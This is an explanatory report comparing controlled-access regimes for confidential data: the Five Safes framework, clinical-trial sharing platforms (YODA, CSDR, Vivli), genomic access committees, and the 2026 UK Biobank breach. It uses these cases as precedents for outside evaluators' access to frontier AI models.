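# Precedents for controlled researcher access in medicine, statistics and security

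## What controlled access is and how the Five Safes describe it

Controlled access means letting approved outsiders study confidential material under conditions, without making it public. It is needed when outsiders have good reason to examine something and its holder has good reason to keep it back. Examples include hospitals' patient records, statistical offices' census and tax returns, and software companies' source code. Publishing personal records in full would expose the people they concern, many of whom gave their information on a promise of confidentiality. Refusing every request also does harm, because it prevents research, but this harm is harder to see because the research never happens.

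*Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) describes a dilemma for public bodies. Their data are most valuable to research when as many people as possible can use them, but unrestricted release would breach the confidentiality that respondents expect. The paper adds that public bodies rarely count the loss to society when a valid project does not go ahead. Historically, these bodies either anonymised the data, had users sign confidentiality agreements, or made researchers come to a secure building. Bodies that anonymise assume they cannot rely on users to help protect the data, while those that depend on signed agreements assume they can.

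In medicine, the main concern is the patient's privacy. People can lose a job or a relationship over a diagnosis, so whoever holds the records has to keep them from employers, insurers, reporters and acquaintances. The people who want access are mostly researchers, such as epidemiologists following the long-term effects of a drug or statisticians rechecking the reported results of a clinical trial. The company or institution that ran a trial, known as its sponsor, may also want to keep parts of the file from competitors. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Five Safe Framework* ties privacy to public trust, without which large-scale health research would be hard to sustain.

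Statistical offices compute official statistics from microdata, the records on single people, households or firms. Surveys normally carry an explicit guarantee of confidentiality, and people who file a tax return expect one. Economists and social scientists want the underlying records because published tables cover only the questions that the statistical office thought to ask. One threat is an intruder who tries to identify a person or a firm, and Desai and colleagues report malicious attacks on figures that statistical offices had put on the open internet. They find that most breaches among academic users are mistakes, followed by cases where researchers ignored a rule because it was inconvenient.

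Computer security has two kinds of secret. The first is the unpatched flaw. Until the vendor repairs it and customers install the repair, anyone who learns of the flaw can attack them. Outsiders usually know this secret already because they found the flaw, and the dispute is over when to tell the public. The second is the vendor's source code, a trade secret that the vendor guards from competitors but that a government may want to inspect before it trusts the product. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that security researchers still face legal and reputational attacks over their work.

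### The five questions

Felix Ritchie devised the Five Safes in 2003 at the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to explain to its board a proposed laboratory where academics could analyse confidential microdata. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recall that the first version had only four controls: projects, people, settings and outputs. "Safe data" had been added by 2008 so that the framework could also describe files that the ONS had anonymised and released openly. The paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton gave the first detailed account of how to use the framework. The data holder answers a question for each control.

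- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? The holder considers law, ethics and public benefit. Its checks can run from none at all, through a checklist, to experts scrutinising a written justification. One awkward case is a project whose results might criticise the data owner.
- Safe people: can the holder trust these researchers to use the data properly? What counts is whether they know the rules and have reason to follow them. Statistical brilliance matters much less.
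- Safe data: could someone identify a person from the records themselves? De-identified data are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers, and they may still be traceable. Postcode, age, sex and occupation together can point to one individual, and so can a single extreme value, such as a man of 109 living in Brussels.
- Safe settings: does the place where the work happens limit unauthorised use? The strictest setting is a secure research environment, a room or remote desktop where researchers can analyse data but not take them away. British health bodies often call it a trusted research environment. At the other extreme is a file on the open internet.
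- Safe outputs: could the published results give something away? A careful economist who writes that one company accounts for nearly all the variation in a sample may have disclosed that company's figures.

Desai and colleagues use "safe" as a scale, although the word suggests a test that an arrangement passes or fails. Records that make every patient easy to recognise score very low on "safe data", but they can still be suitable for research if the other controls are strict. Desai and colleagues borrow a comparison with a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo, where each slider moves separately and the listener judges the combined sound.

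In practice, the holder first answers each question separately, then judges the whole plan. Suppose epidemiologists ask to use a dataset. According to Desai and colleagues, the holder's judgment of their purpose shouldn't depend on the facility, since the quality of a computer room has no bearing on whether the purpose is ethical. The holder should judge the purpose as if a good enough facility existed, and decide separately what a good enough facility would be. If no such facility is available, the plan fails, but the judgment of the purpose doesn't change.

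Judging the controls together lets a strong one make up for a weak one. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, explain this by separating the flow of detailed data to a limited group of researchers from the flow of results from those researchers to the public. A statistical office can give a few vetted people very detailed records under close oversight, as long as it also checks what they publish. If it has already removed whatever could identify someone, it can let anyone have the data.

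There is no fixed rate for trading one control against another. Green and Ritchie stress that although the questions are separable, the risks depend on each other: a researcher's chance of making a mistake depends partly on the computer system, and how well the system's restrictions work depends on the researcher's training. Adding up five scores would therefore mean little. They also doubt that anyone can credibly quantify even a single control, because every estimate of disclosure risk starts from guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. They see this reliance on judgement as a strength, but *Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique of the framework, objects that it provides no specific security properties.

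### One dataset, three forms of access

A health service might hold a record of every hospital admission over ten years, with the patient's name, postcode and age, and the date, diagnosis and treatment. It could offer these records as a public file, as a download under contract, or in a locked room. The settings below follow an illustration by Green and Ritchie, who apply different levels of control to versions of the same dataset.

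| Control | Public file | Download under contract | Locked room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: a person reviews the application |
| People | None | Some: the user accepts a licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance on storage and use | High: isolated computers |
| Outputs | None | None | High: staff check every result by hand |
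| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: names and other direct identifiers removed |

Once the public file is online, the health service cannot control who uses it or why, so all the protection has to come from changes to the records. It might replace dates with years, postcodes with regions and ages with ten-year bands, and merge the rare diagnoses. A student could still count asthma admissions by region. Under the contract, the service knows who has a copy and has some grounds to trust them, but it cannot see what they do on their laptops, so it might restore the exact diagnosis and keep the geography coarse. A researcher who wants to test whether children living beside a particular motorway are admitted more often would need the locked room, because the postcodes are available only there. They would have to apply, take a training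 course, perhaps travel by train, and wait while staff check the results.

All three forms exist. Bailie and Gong cite the US Census Bureau's public samples from its American Community Survey, the Basic Microdata files that registered users can download from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in the United States, where researchers work on confidential records inside a secure facility. (They class a public file as an output, so in their scheme its strict treatment appears under "outputs" and not under "data".)

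The table is not a ranking. A public file is expensive to prepare, but each additional user then costs almost nothing, while a locked room needs staff for as long as it is open. Desai and colleagues think it matters more that tighter rules on projects, people, settings and outputs take time and money without restricting what a study can find, whereas removing detail from the records destroys information that some study may have needed. They therefore advise settling the level of detail last, once the holder knows who will use the data and where. Many holders offer several versions of the same data at once. ONS's Quarterly Labour Force Survey is available through almost every route the office has, from public tables through licensed files to the secure laboratory. Because the controls other than "safe data" usually tighten together, statisticians often draw these routes as a single line, the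 data access spectrum, with open files at one end and fully detailed records in a secure room at the other.

### What access to an AI model can mean

Companies that develop the most capable AI models now face the same problem. A model consists largely of its weights, the many numbers set during training, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run or retrain the model without the developer. Outside researchers want to find out whether a model can help with an attack, deceives its users or treats groups of people differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access.

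With black-box access, a researcher sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, and lets the researcher train the model further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and records of a deployed system but none of the model's internals.

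Each level of access carries some risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even plain queries can be used to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and full access could allow someone to steal the weights. Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tests through an interface, so that the weights never leave the company.

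How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit models, varying how far into a model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large the auditing network was. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than seeing the internals when measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups, but seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. Time and background information matter as well. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

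Developers mostly decide all this themselves. A European Union code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a company gives access to non-public material, it usually does so under a one-off contract that the public seldom sees, and that the company can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

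Several companies widened access in the autumn of 2026, and the published terms show how much discretion they kept. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives the terms for staff from the nonprofit to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They may use a handful of models, read the raw reasoning and review selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, except that it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and an unredacted version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new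 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says the pilot is not comparable to employee-level access.

Anthropic has gone further on access, and the main restrictions are on publication. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and explained that Anthropic could not publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers,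 so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

More than a hundred signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) call for embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. They want redactions to be time-limited and made only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also want broader access for independent researchers who are not embedded in any company. Brundage and colleagues observe that many other industries already let independent reviewers read sensitive material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Medicine, official statistics and computer security have had to settle the same points that AI developers and evaluators are now negotiating contract by contract, and have done so for long enough that there is a record of the results.

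## Who decides on requests for clinical trial data

Researchers who want to recheck a drug trial, or use it to answer a question its sponsor didn't ask, need individual participant data, which are the separate records of each person in the trial. They often also want the clinical study report, the sponsor's long account of the trial's methods and results for a regulator. Drug companies began sharing both with outsiders on a large scale around 2013. Much of this sharing goes through three organisations: the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, the website ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) and the non-profit platform Vivli. All three ask researchers for similar paperwork, but they differ in who can refuse a request.

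### One request from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an antipsychotic drug causes more weight gain in women than in men. The team first searches a platform's public catalogue for relevant trials. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes a catalogue that links each trial to its public registration and publications, and shows whether the protocol and analysis plan come with the data. If a trial the team needs isn't listed, the team can ask for it. In YODA's early years, the median wait for an answer was 15 days.

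Researchers then submit a written proposal that sets out the question, the trials needed, the statistical methods, the team, its funding and conflicts of interest, and a plan to publish. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, a guide by researchers who obtained two datasets through CSDR, says that submitting a request with the study protocol attached takes 30 to 60 minutes. YODA co-founder Joseph Ross says in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that a plan fixed in advance lets journal reviewers check whether the researchers kept to it.

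Staff check that the form is complete. CSDR and Vivli, unlike YODA, also require the research team to include a qualified statistician. The sponsor then checks whether the request is feasible, such as whether the trial recorded the variables the team needs. After that, reviewers judge, only at a high level, whether the question matters to medicine and whether the proposed methods could answer it. CSDR's *Review of Requests* warns researchers not to present an approval as a scientific endorsement.

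An approved team must still sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what researchers and their institution may do with the data. YODA's version bars researchers from trying to identify patients, passing on the data, or using it in litigation or for commercial purposes. It lasts a year and can be renewed. Researchers must also tell the company about notable safety findings, because manufacturers must by law report these to regulators. University lawyers can take a long time over such contracts. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), YODA wrote three standard templates to avoid negotiating each one.

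The team usually works in a secure research environment. For trials from Johnson & Johnson, the main company behind YODA, this is a remote platform. Ross and colleagues report that early users found the platform hard to learn and sometimes lost work when programs closed. Bringing in trials from elsewhere was also difficult, a serious limitation for anyone pooling several companies' data. YODA allows work outside the platform only as an exception.

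The researchers have to make their findings public. YODA requires a summary of results even from those who never publish a paper, and posts it online. Researchers keep access for five years after finishing so that they can answer questions about their work, but any new analysis needs a new request.

YODA and CSDR charge researchers nothing, and *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes access through Vivli as free. The main burden is the wait. *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide for researchers updated in January 2026, gives a target of 30 days for the decision and another 30 to supply the data once the agreement is signed. CSDR tells applicants to expect a decision after about 90 days. For the 47 proposals CSDR received in 2021, its *Metrics* report averages of two months for the first checks, one month for the panel stage and 1.4 months for the contract. The whole process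 took 5.5 months on average, but this figure covers only four proposals.

Getting trial data can take more than a year. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a team that asked YODA for data from three trials in May 2020. The data were not ready. In March 2021, YODA wrote that researchers could request them, and the team received the data that October.

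### Who can refuse

YODA grew out of a 2011 request from the device maker Medtronic, which asked Yale to arrange two independent analyses of all its trials of a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery, and then to share the data more widely. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. As a condition of taking part, Yale has the final say over the criteria for access and each request. Clinical researchers at YODA review the requests without seeing the applicant's name or funder. If they can't judge a proposal's merit, they call in outside experts and consult an independent steering committee.

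Johnson & Johnson also reviews each request without knowing who sent it. It reports whether the data exist in usable form and whether it is already doing a similar analysis, which is not a ground for refusal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) explains that researchers send YODA their manuscript when they submit it to a journal, and that the company has no input on its substance. The National Academy of Medicine adds that the company receives a copy of the abstract.

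Yale's authority covers only trials that Johnson & Johnson is already able and willing to share. The company agreed with Yale which kinds of trial to share, and the scheme excludes early safety studies in healthy volunteers and trials that ended less than 18 months ago. When someone asks for a trial that is not yet on the platform, the company assesses whether it can legally and practically supply the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's claim that Johnson & Johnson can't restrict sharing for any reason is therefore too strong.

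CSDR began as a website that the British drug maker GSK set up in May 2013, and other companies joined from January 2014. Two years later, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research foundation, took over choosing the review panel's members to make the panel more independent of the companies, according to its *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed*. CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* now provides for a chair and three members, with an independent consultant as secretary.

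The panel sees a proposal only after the sponsors have cleared it. A sponsor can stop a request that goes beyond what patients consented to, needs data the trial never collected, or competes with the sponsor's own publication plan. In exceptional cases, some sponsors may also refuse because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. The panel then considers scientific merit, the publication plan, conflicts of interest and the team's qualifications. Researchers cannot appeal its decision, but the panel may invite them to resubmit.

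Vivli opened in July 2018 and lets each contributor choose whether requests go to the platform's independent panel or to the contributor's own review. Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) gives the panel a chair and three members, and 30 days to review a proposal. The panel includes expertise in statistics and ethics, as well as a lay perspective. Contributors cannot influence the members or overturn their decisions. However, the charter lets some contributors that use the panel decline requests that do not meet their own data-sharing criteria.

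Pfizer reviews requests for its data on Vivli itself, but it forwards any that it rejects on scientific merit to an independent panel, which makes the final decision. This is closer to an appeal than anything in CSDR's rules, though it doesn't cover refusals on other grounds, such as company policy.

CSDR's *Independent Review Panel* and Vivli's *Independent Review Panel* list the same chair, secretary and public member. Wellcome also used to appoint and run Vivli's panel, under a charter that Vivli (2020) published, but Vivli has since taken over the contracts and payments. Because the panels overlap so much, what a company is allowed to do before a request reaches them probably matters more than which panel hears it.

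### Where the three stand in 2026

| | YODA | CSDR | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | Over 500 (January 2026) | 3,072 (April 2024) | 8,711 (October 2026) |
| Data suppliers | Johnson & Johnson, Kenvue | 17 sponsors and funders (undated) | 59 contributors |
| Date of request figures | August 2018 | April 2024 | October 2026 |
| Requests | 100 | 757 | 2,233 |
| Approved | 90 | 484 | 1,054 |
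| Refused | 0 | 26 by sponsors; 91 by the panel, including advice to resubmit | 281 |
| Withdrawn or lapsed | 8 | 151 before a decision | 865 |

Vivli's categories add up to more than its total number of requests, so its figures don't give a clear approval rate. One likely reason is that a request for several companies' trials can succeed with one company and fail with another.

YODA has kept growing, with 431 approved proposals by January 2025, but it still depends on very few companies. Its two current partners are Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, which used to be Johnson & Johnson's consumer-health business. Medtronic stopped offering its data in 2015 after more than a year without a request.

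CSDR has shrunk. Applied Clinical Trials' *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017) gave a higher count than CSDR's own figure for April 2024, the latest on a page that is meant to be updated monthly. GSK, which founded CSDR, has sent all new requests to Vivli since 2023, according to CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*. At least ten of the twelve companies in CSDR's table of enquiries about unlisted trials now also contribute to Vivli. Vivli is expanding, and announced a European arm in its *2025 Progress Report* (2025).

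### How independent the decisions are

Companies pay for much of this system. Ross and colleagues, who include employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, state that industry partners have covered YODA's entire cost. Vivli's reviewers are paid for each review from fees that Vivli administers on the contributors' behalf. Companies also choose which trials to list. Critics argue that a panel is not fully independent if it depends on sponsors for its funding and for the trials it lists. Defenders answer that the platforms publish their decisions and approve most requests. Applied Clinical Trials reported that a team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute examined the early platforms and found that panels had rejected 6.8 percent of the proposals that reached them.

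CSDR's panel approved 84 percent of the proposals it decided. Of all proposals submitted, 64 percent won approval, and about half ended with the data available to the researchers. Most of the rest lapsed because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying. CSDR's totals don't show how many gave up because of delay, although *Opening clinical trial data*, an early account by researchers who had submitted four proposals, calls the process "time consuming and demotivating".

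These numbers give little sign that the companies' money has led panels to block requests. YODA had rejected no proposals by August 2018, although it sent back 36 of its first 100 for revision. CSDR's panel turned back more proposals than the sponsors did. It may have applied a stricter scientific standard or spared the sponsors from having to refuse requests themselves, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

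The complaint about listing has much more support. By September 2022 researchers had asked CSDR's sponsors about 1,791 unlisted trials, and the sponsors had said no to 1,034, or 58 percent. GSK turned down 28 percent and the Japanese firm Eisai 91 percent, though some of this gap may come from which trials people asked for. At YODA, 83 of 207 unlisted trials were unavailable in August 2018, mostly because they were too recent, still awaiting regulatory approval or outside the agreed scope. In 11 cases a commercial partner had not agreed to share. None of the 83 was unavailable because of a failure to de-identify the data. Panels' approval rates don't include these refusals because no panel considered the requests.

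Sponsors can refuse requests for data from trials listed on Vivli, and Vivli publishes the refusals. Each entry in the main lists it had posted by April 2026 is one company's refusal of one request. In 25 entries, the company's reason was that the request competed with its own publication plan, and in another 15 it was a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Companies cited a reasonable likelihood that someone could identify a patient in only ten. The German company Boehringer Ingelheim made ten of the 25 refusals over publication plans, including one for a study of beta blockers in patients with heart failure. At YODA, a company's plan to do similar work would not have stopped the request.

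In the largest group, with more than 70 entries, companies cited legal, contractual or consent terms, and over half of these entries come from Roche. Such terms can justify a refusal, but an applicant who has seen neither the contract nor the consent form can't check whether they do. Four companies refused one request for data on advanced liver cancer. Bayer had not collected the data, Roche and GSK cited legal or consent terms, and Boehringer Ingelheim feared that someone could identify a patient.

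These refusals are few beside more than a thousand approvals, and outsiders can count them only because Vivli publishes them, but sponsors can still refuse requests. YODA takes away more of that power than the other two platforms do, and its only current partners are Johnson & Johnson and its former subsidiary. Vivli, which leaves contributors a choice, has 59. Companies may have other reasons to prefer Vivli, such as its size, but where sharing is voluntary, a platform that asks sponsors to give up the power to refuse may attract few of them.

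## Access committees for genomes and biobanks, and the UK Biobank breach

Researchers who use Johnson & Johnson's trial data normally have to work on a remote platform. Genetic databases began with a different system, in which a committee approved the researcher, the university signed a contract, and the researcher downloaded the files. Protection then depended on people keeping to the contract. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, worked this way from 2012. In April 2026 it learned that some of its records were for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

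### Why genomes are controlled even without names

A genome can identify a person even with the name removed, because the sequence is almost unique to them. Anyone with a second sample from that person, or their entry in a genealogy database, can match the two. In 2008 the geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they could use a person's genetic profile to tell whether that person's DNA was part of a large pool, even if they knew only how common each variant was in the pool. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by taking such figures for its genetic studies off the open internet. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used genealogy websites to infer surnames from men's Y chromosomes. By adding ages and home states, they identified nearly 50 people in families that had given DNA to research.

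A genome also reveals information about relatives, who may never have agreed to take part. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Regulatory issues*, its discussion of genomics, that any disclosure will involve them too.

### What an access committee decides

A data access committee approves or refuses requests for a controlled dataset. Its main task is to check that the proposed study fits what participants agreed to. If volunteers gave their DNA only for research on diabetes, the committee has to turn down a study of schizophrenia, however good it is. If they agreed to health research in general, it can approve both.

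NIH runs the main American repository, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Institutions that deposit data certify the limits that consent forms place on its use, and each dataset carries a standard label, such as general research use or research on one named disease. Committees of NIH staff compare each request with the label. They do not rank requests by scientific merit, which the trial platforms' panels do in part. An official at the applicant's university must also sign, which makes the university answerable for the files. Approval lasts a year, and researchers must report their progress to renew it. NIH can suspend or end access for anyone who breaks the terms.

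Institutes near Cambridge and in Barcelona jointly run the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), which stores files but does not decide who gets them. Each depositor names its own committee, which may be the standing panel of a large consortium or little more than the scientist who led the study. This leaves the decision with people who know the consent forms and the local law. But a researcher who wants twenty datasets may have to apply to twenty committees, each with its own form and contract.

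A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that gathers childhood cancer genomes reported in 2019 that its separate requests for controlled datasets could take months. Software might speed up the work of matching research proposals to consent limits. In 2021 Moran Cabili and colleagues translated the consent limits on datasets at the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, into a standard vocabulary. They could code 118 of 123 limits and all 52 research proposals they tried, and their software's decisions always agreed with the human committee's. This suggests that matching is fairly mechanical once someone has coded the consent form. The study can't show whether two of the EGA's many committees would treat the same request alike.

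UK Biobank has one central committee and an easier matching task, because every participant agreed to the same use of their data, which is health-related research in the public interest by academic or commercial researchers anywhere in the world. Its Oversight Committee's report, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), describes the checks. Staff confirm that an institution has a record of health research and check it and its researchers against sanctions lists. Ethicists from Ethox, an outside ethics centre, review applications, and the committee can ask a panel of participants for advice. The institution then signs a non-negotiable contract, normally for three years. It must report every year on who is using the data, and UK Biobank compares the resulting publications with the approved plan.

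At first, the committee gave researchers access only to the data needed to answer a question they had named. From 2016, it also allowed access to broad datasets for exploratory work.

American rules on where data go have become stricter. Since January 2025, NIH has required new and renewing users to meet a federal standard for securing sensitive information on computer systems outside the federal government. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month restricts deals that would give those countries genetic data on more than 100 Americans.

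Security is only part of the motive for such limits. *Genomic Data as a National Strategic Resource* (2023), published two years before the American ban, describes how governments increasingly see genetic collections as assets to compete over, and may exclude foreigners to gain an advantage. Britain has preferred case-by-case judgment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*, the government expects a risk assessment before health data go to a country whose data protection it does not recognise as equivalent. UK Biobank sought Chinese users, and in 2019 senior figures from two of its funders attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage them.

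### From downloads to a cloud platform

UK Biobank's contract required researchers to keep downloaded records secure, not share them with anyone, and delete them when the project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received downloads.

UK Biobank made the first change because its data had grown too large for most researchers to store. Whole genome sequences for 500,000 people run to petabytes, so in 2020 it began building a cloud-based Research Analysis Platform, which it opened to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could study the sequences only on the platform, but they could still download most other data, such as questionnaires, clinic measurements and health outcomes.

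In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for everything. It marked its own files as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing workspaces. Researchers still had to download their results to publish them, and nobody checked what a results file contained. Someone could therefore copy participants' records into a new file, label it as analysis and download it. Training and the contract forbade this, but the software did not prevent it. The company that ran the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

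UK Biobank knew that it did not check files before they left its platform. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had these checks, known as output checking. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system, due in 2027. In the meantime it left the other data on the platform without these checks. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes how Our Future Health, another British health study, has an "airlock" for results, an independent access board and a review of each applicant's country.

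Before the listings were discovered, the British medical privacy campaign medConfidential complained in its *Annex 4* that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". The campaign also asked why the list of projects exempt from using the platform was secret, and accused UK Biobank of accepting what applicants said about their nationality without checking it.

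### Three listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba where individuals sell to each other. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or statistics already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records.

The first listing advertised tables on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank approached the seller as a potential buyer, obtained screenshots and matched them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher reported that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale. UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee, also unregistered, had gained access through a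 registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing team contacted the seller and examined the dataset, it turned out to have gone to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, and may reconsider when the investigation ends. It also banned Second Xiangya and Tongji.

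Most of this account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not verify it independently. The Oversight Committee does not know what motivated the sellers or who stood to gain. It believes nobody bought the data, although UK Biobank's own contractor obtained an extract from one listing. According to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), the minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that UK Biobank could not be entirely sure what the listings had included, because Alibaba had taken them down.

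The Oversight Committee was also made up of insiders, although BioNews (2026) calls it independent. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, one as chair of the Access Committee, and the secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out about the breach without the anonymous email.

### The shutdown

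UK Biobank told the government on 20 April and its full board the next day, a week after the email. On 23 April, at the government's request, it closed the platform to everyone and stopped analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers that day and predicted that the platform would reopen in early May. Some replied that they would miss thesis deadlines or funding milestones.

UK Biobank published a notice online as Murray spoke, but participants had to wait longer for a personal message. It emailed about 313,000 people over four days from 28 April and sent letters to another 112,000 in the first week of May. The Oversight Committee found that the timing angered participants more than anything else, because many had already heard the news from the media.

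By 22 May, only 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier press stories about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals. These small numbers are weak evidence that participants felt safe, because withdrawing does not bring back copies of the data that have already been taken.

### What approval and contracts could not do

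The committee had approved the projects and their institutions, but it never considered the two people who reportedly took the data, because they had not applied. Better vetting of applicants would therefore not have caught them. The contracts gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals, but only after the data were on sale, and it still had to rely on the hospitals' assurance that they had deleted their copies.

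Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue after approval, and that technical measures such as audit logs should be paired with institutions accountable for what happens to the data. UK Biobank already had a version of this, at least formally, in the annual reports where institutions declared their compliance. Its Oversight Committee describes these declarations as "a real-time mechanism", although institutions submit them only once a year.

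An output check would have made the exports much harder, but the Oversight Committee is too confident in concluding that, with one in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". Checking files does not stop someone from using a colleague's account to read records on the screen, and it does not remove copies downloaded years ago. By UK Biobank's count, about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Some researchers have also published participants' data by accident, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub, when they posted the analysis code that journals ask for.

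A country ban like NIH's would have kept out all the hospitals that UK Biobank banned. It would also have excluded every honest researcher in China and broken the consent form's promise of access on equal terms for researchers around the world. Accidental uploads from permitted countries would have continued.

### How easily someone could identify a participant

To reassure people, UK Biobank says that researchers never receive names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. It also withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, and it gives locations only on request, to the nearest square kilometre or a similarly coarse area. In 14 years it has heard of no case in which anyone identified a participant without that person's cooperation, which it expresses as a rate of less than one in 500,000. But the figure covers only cases it heard about, and someone who recognised a neighbour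 or an employee in the records would have little reason to report it.

medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) objects that de-identification only stops people from finding a stranger. Anyone who already knows something about a participant, the group argues, can use it to find the record and read the rest. Someone who knows roughly when a colleague was born, broke a hip and had a heart attack might find a single match.

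Both claims can be true, because a stranger browsing the records and an acquaintance searching for one person face different tasks. In the Oversight Committee's report, the chair's covering letter assures participants that the data contain no indirectly identifiable information, but an annex acknowledges that genetic sequences are inherently unique to a person. The annex calls the practical risk relatively small, because an intruder would need a second, named sample to compare. The committee concedes that research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and nobody yet has a sound estimate of the risk. The committee also worries that newer AI models could make matching easier or reproduce records on which researchers had trained them.

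The two sides also disagree about how much data has leaked. In a June reply, medConfidential (2026) asserted that the NHS data, the questionnaires and the genetic summaries have all leaked, and that the Oversight Committee's report omits this. The committee acknowledges the accidental uploads and the undeleted copies but considers the April incident contained.

### Reforms and a slow reopening

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all:

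1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to write to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of UK Biobank's systems.
4. Review the access process from end to end, including the use of tougher sanctions.
5. Set up an in-house security team to look for misuse and leaked data.
6. Have researchers delete downloaded copies, and audit a selection based on risk.
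7. Block downloads of participants' records from the platform, with manual checks first and automated ones later.
8. Commission research into the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

Removing the old copies may be the hardest part. The contract lets UK Biobank audit institutions, but an auditor who finds nothing on a hospital's servers cannot rule out a copy on somebody's laptop.

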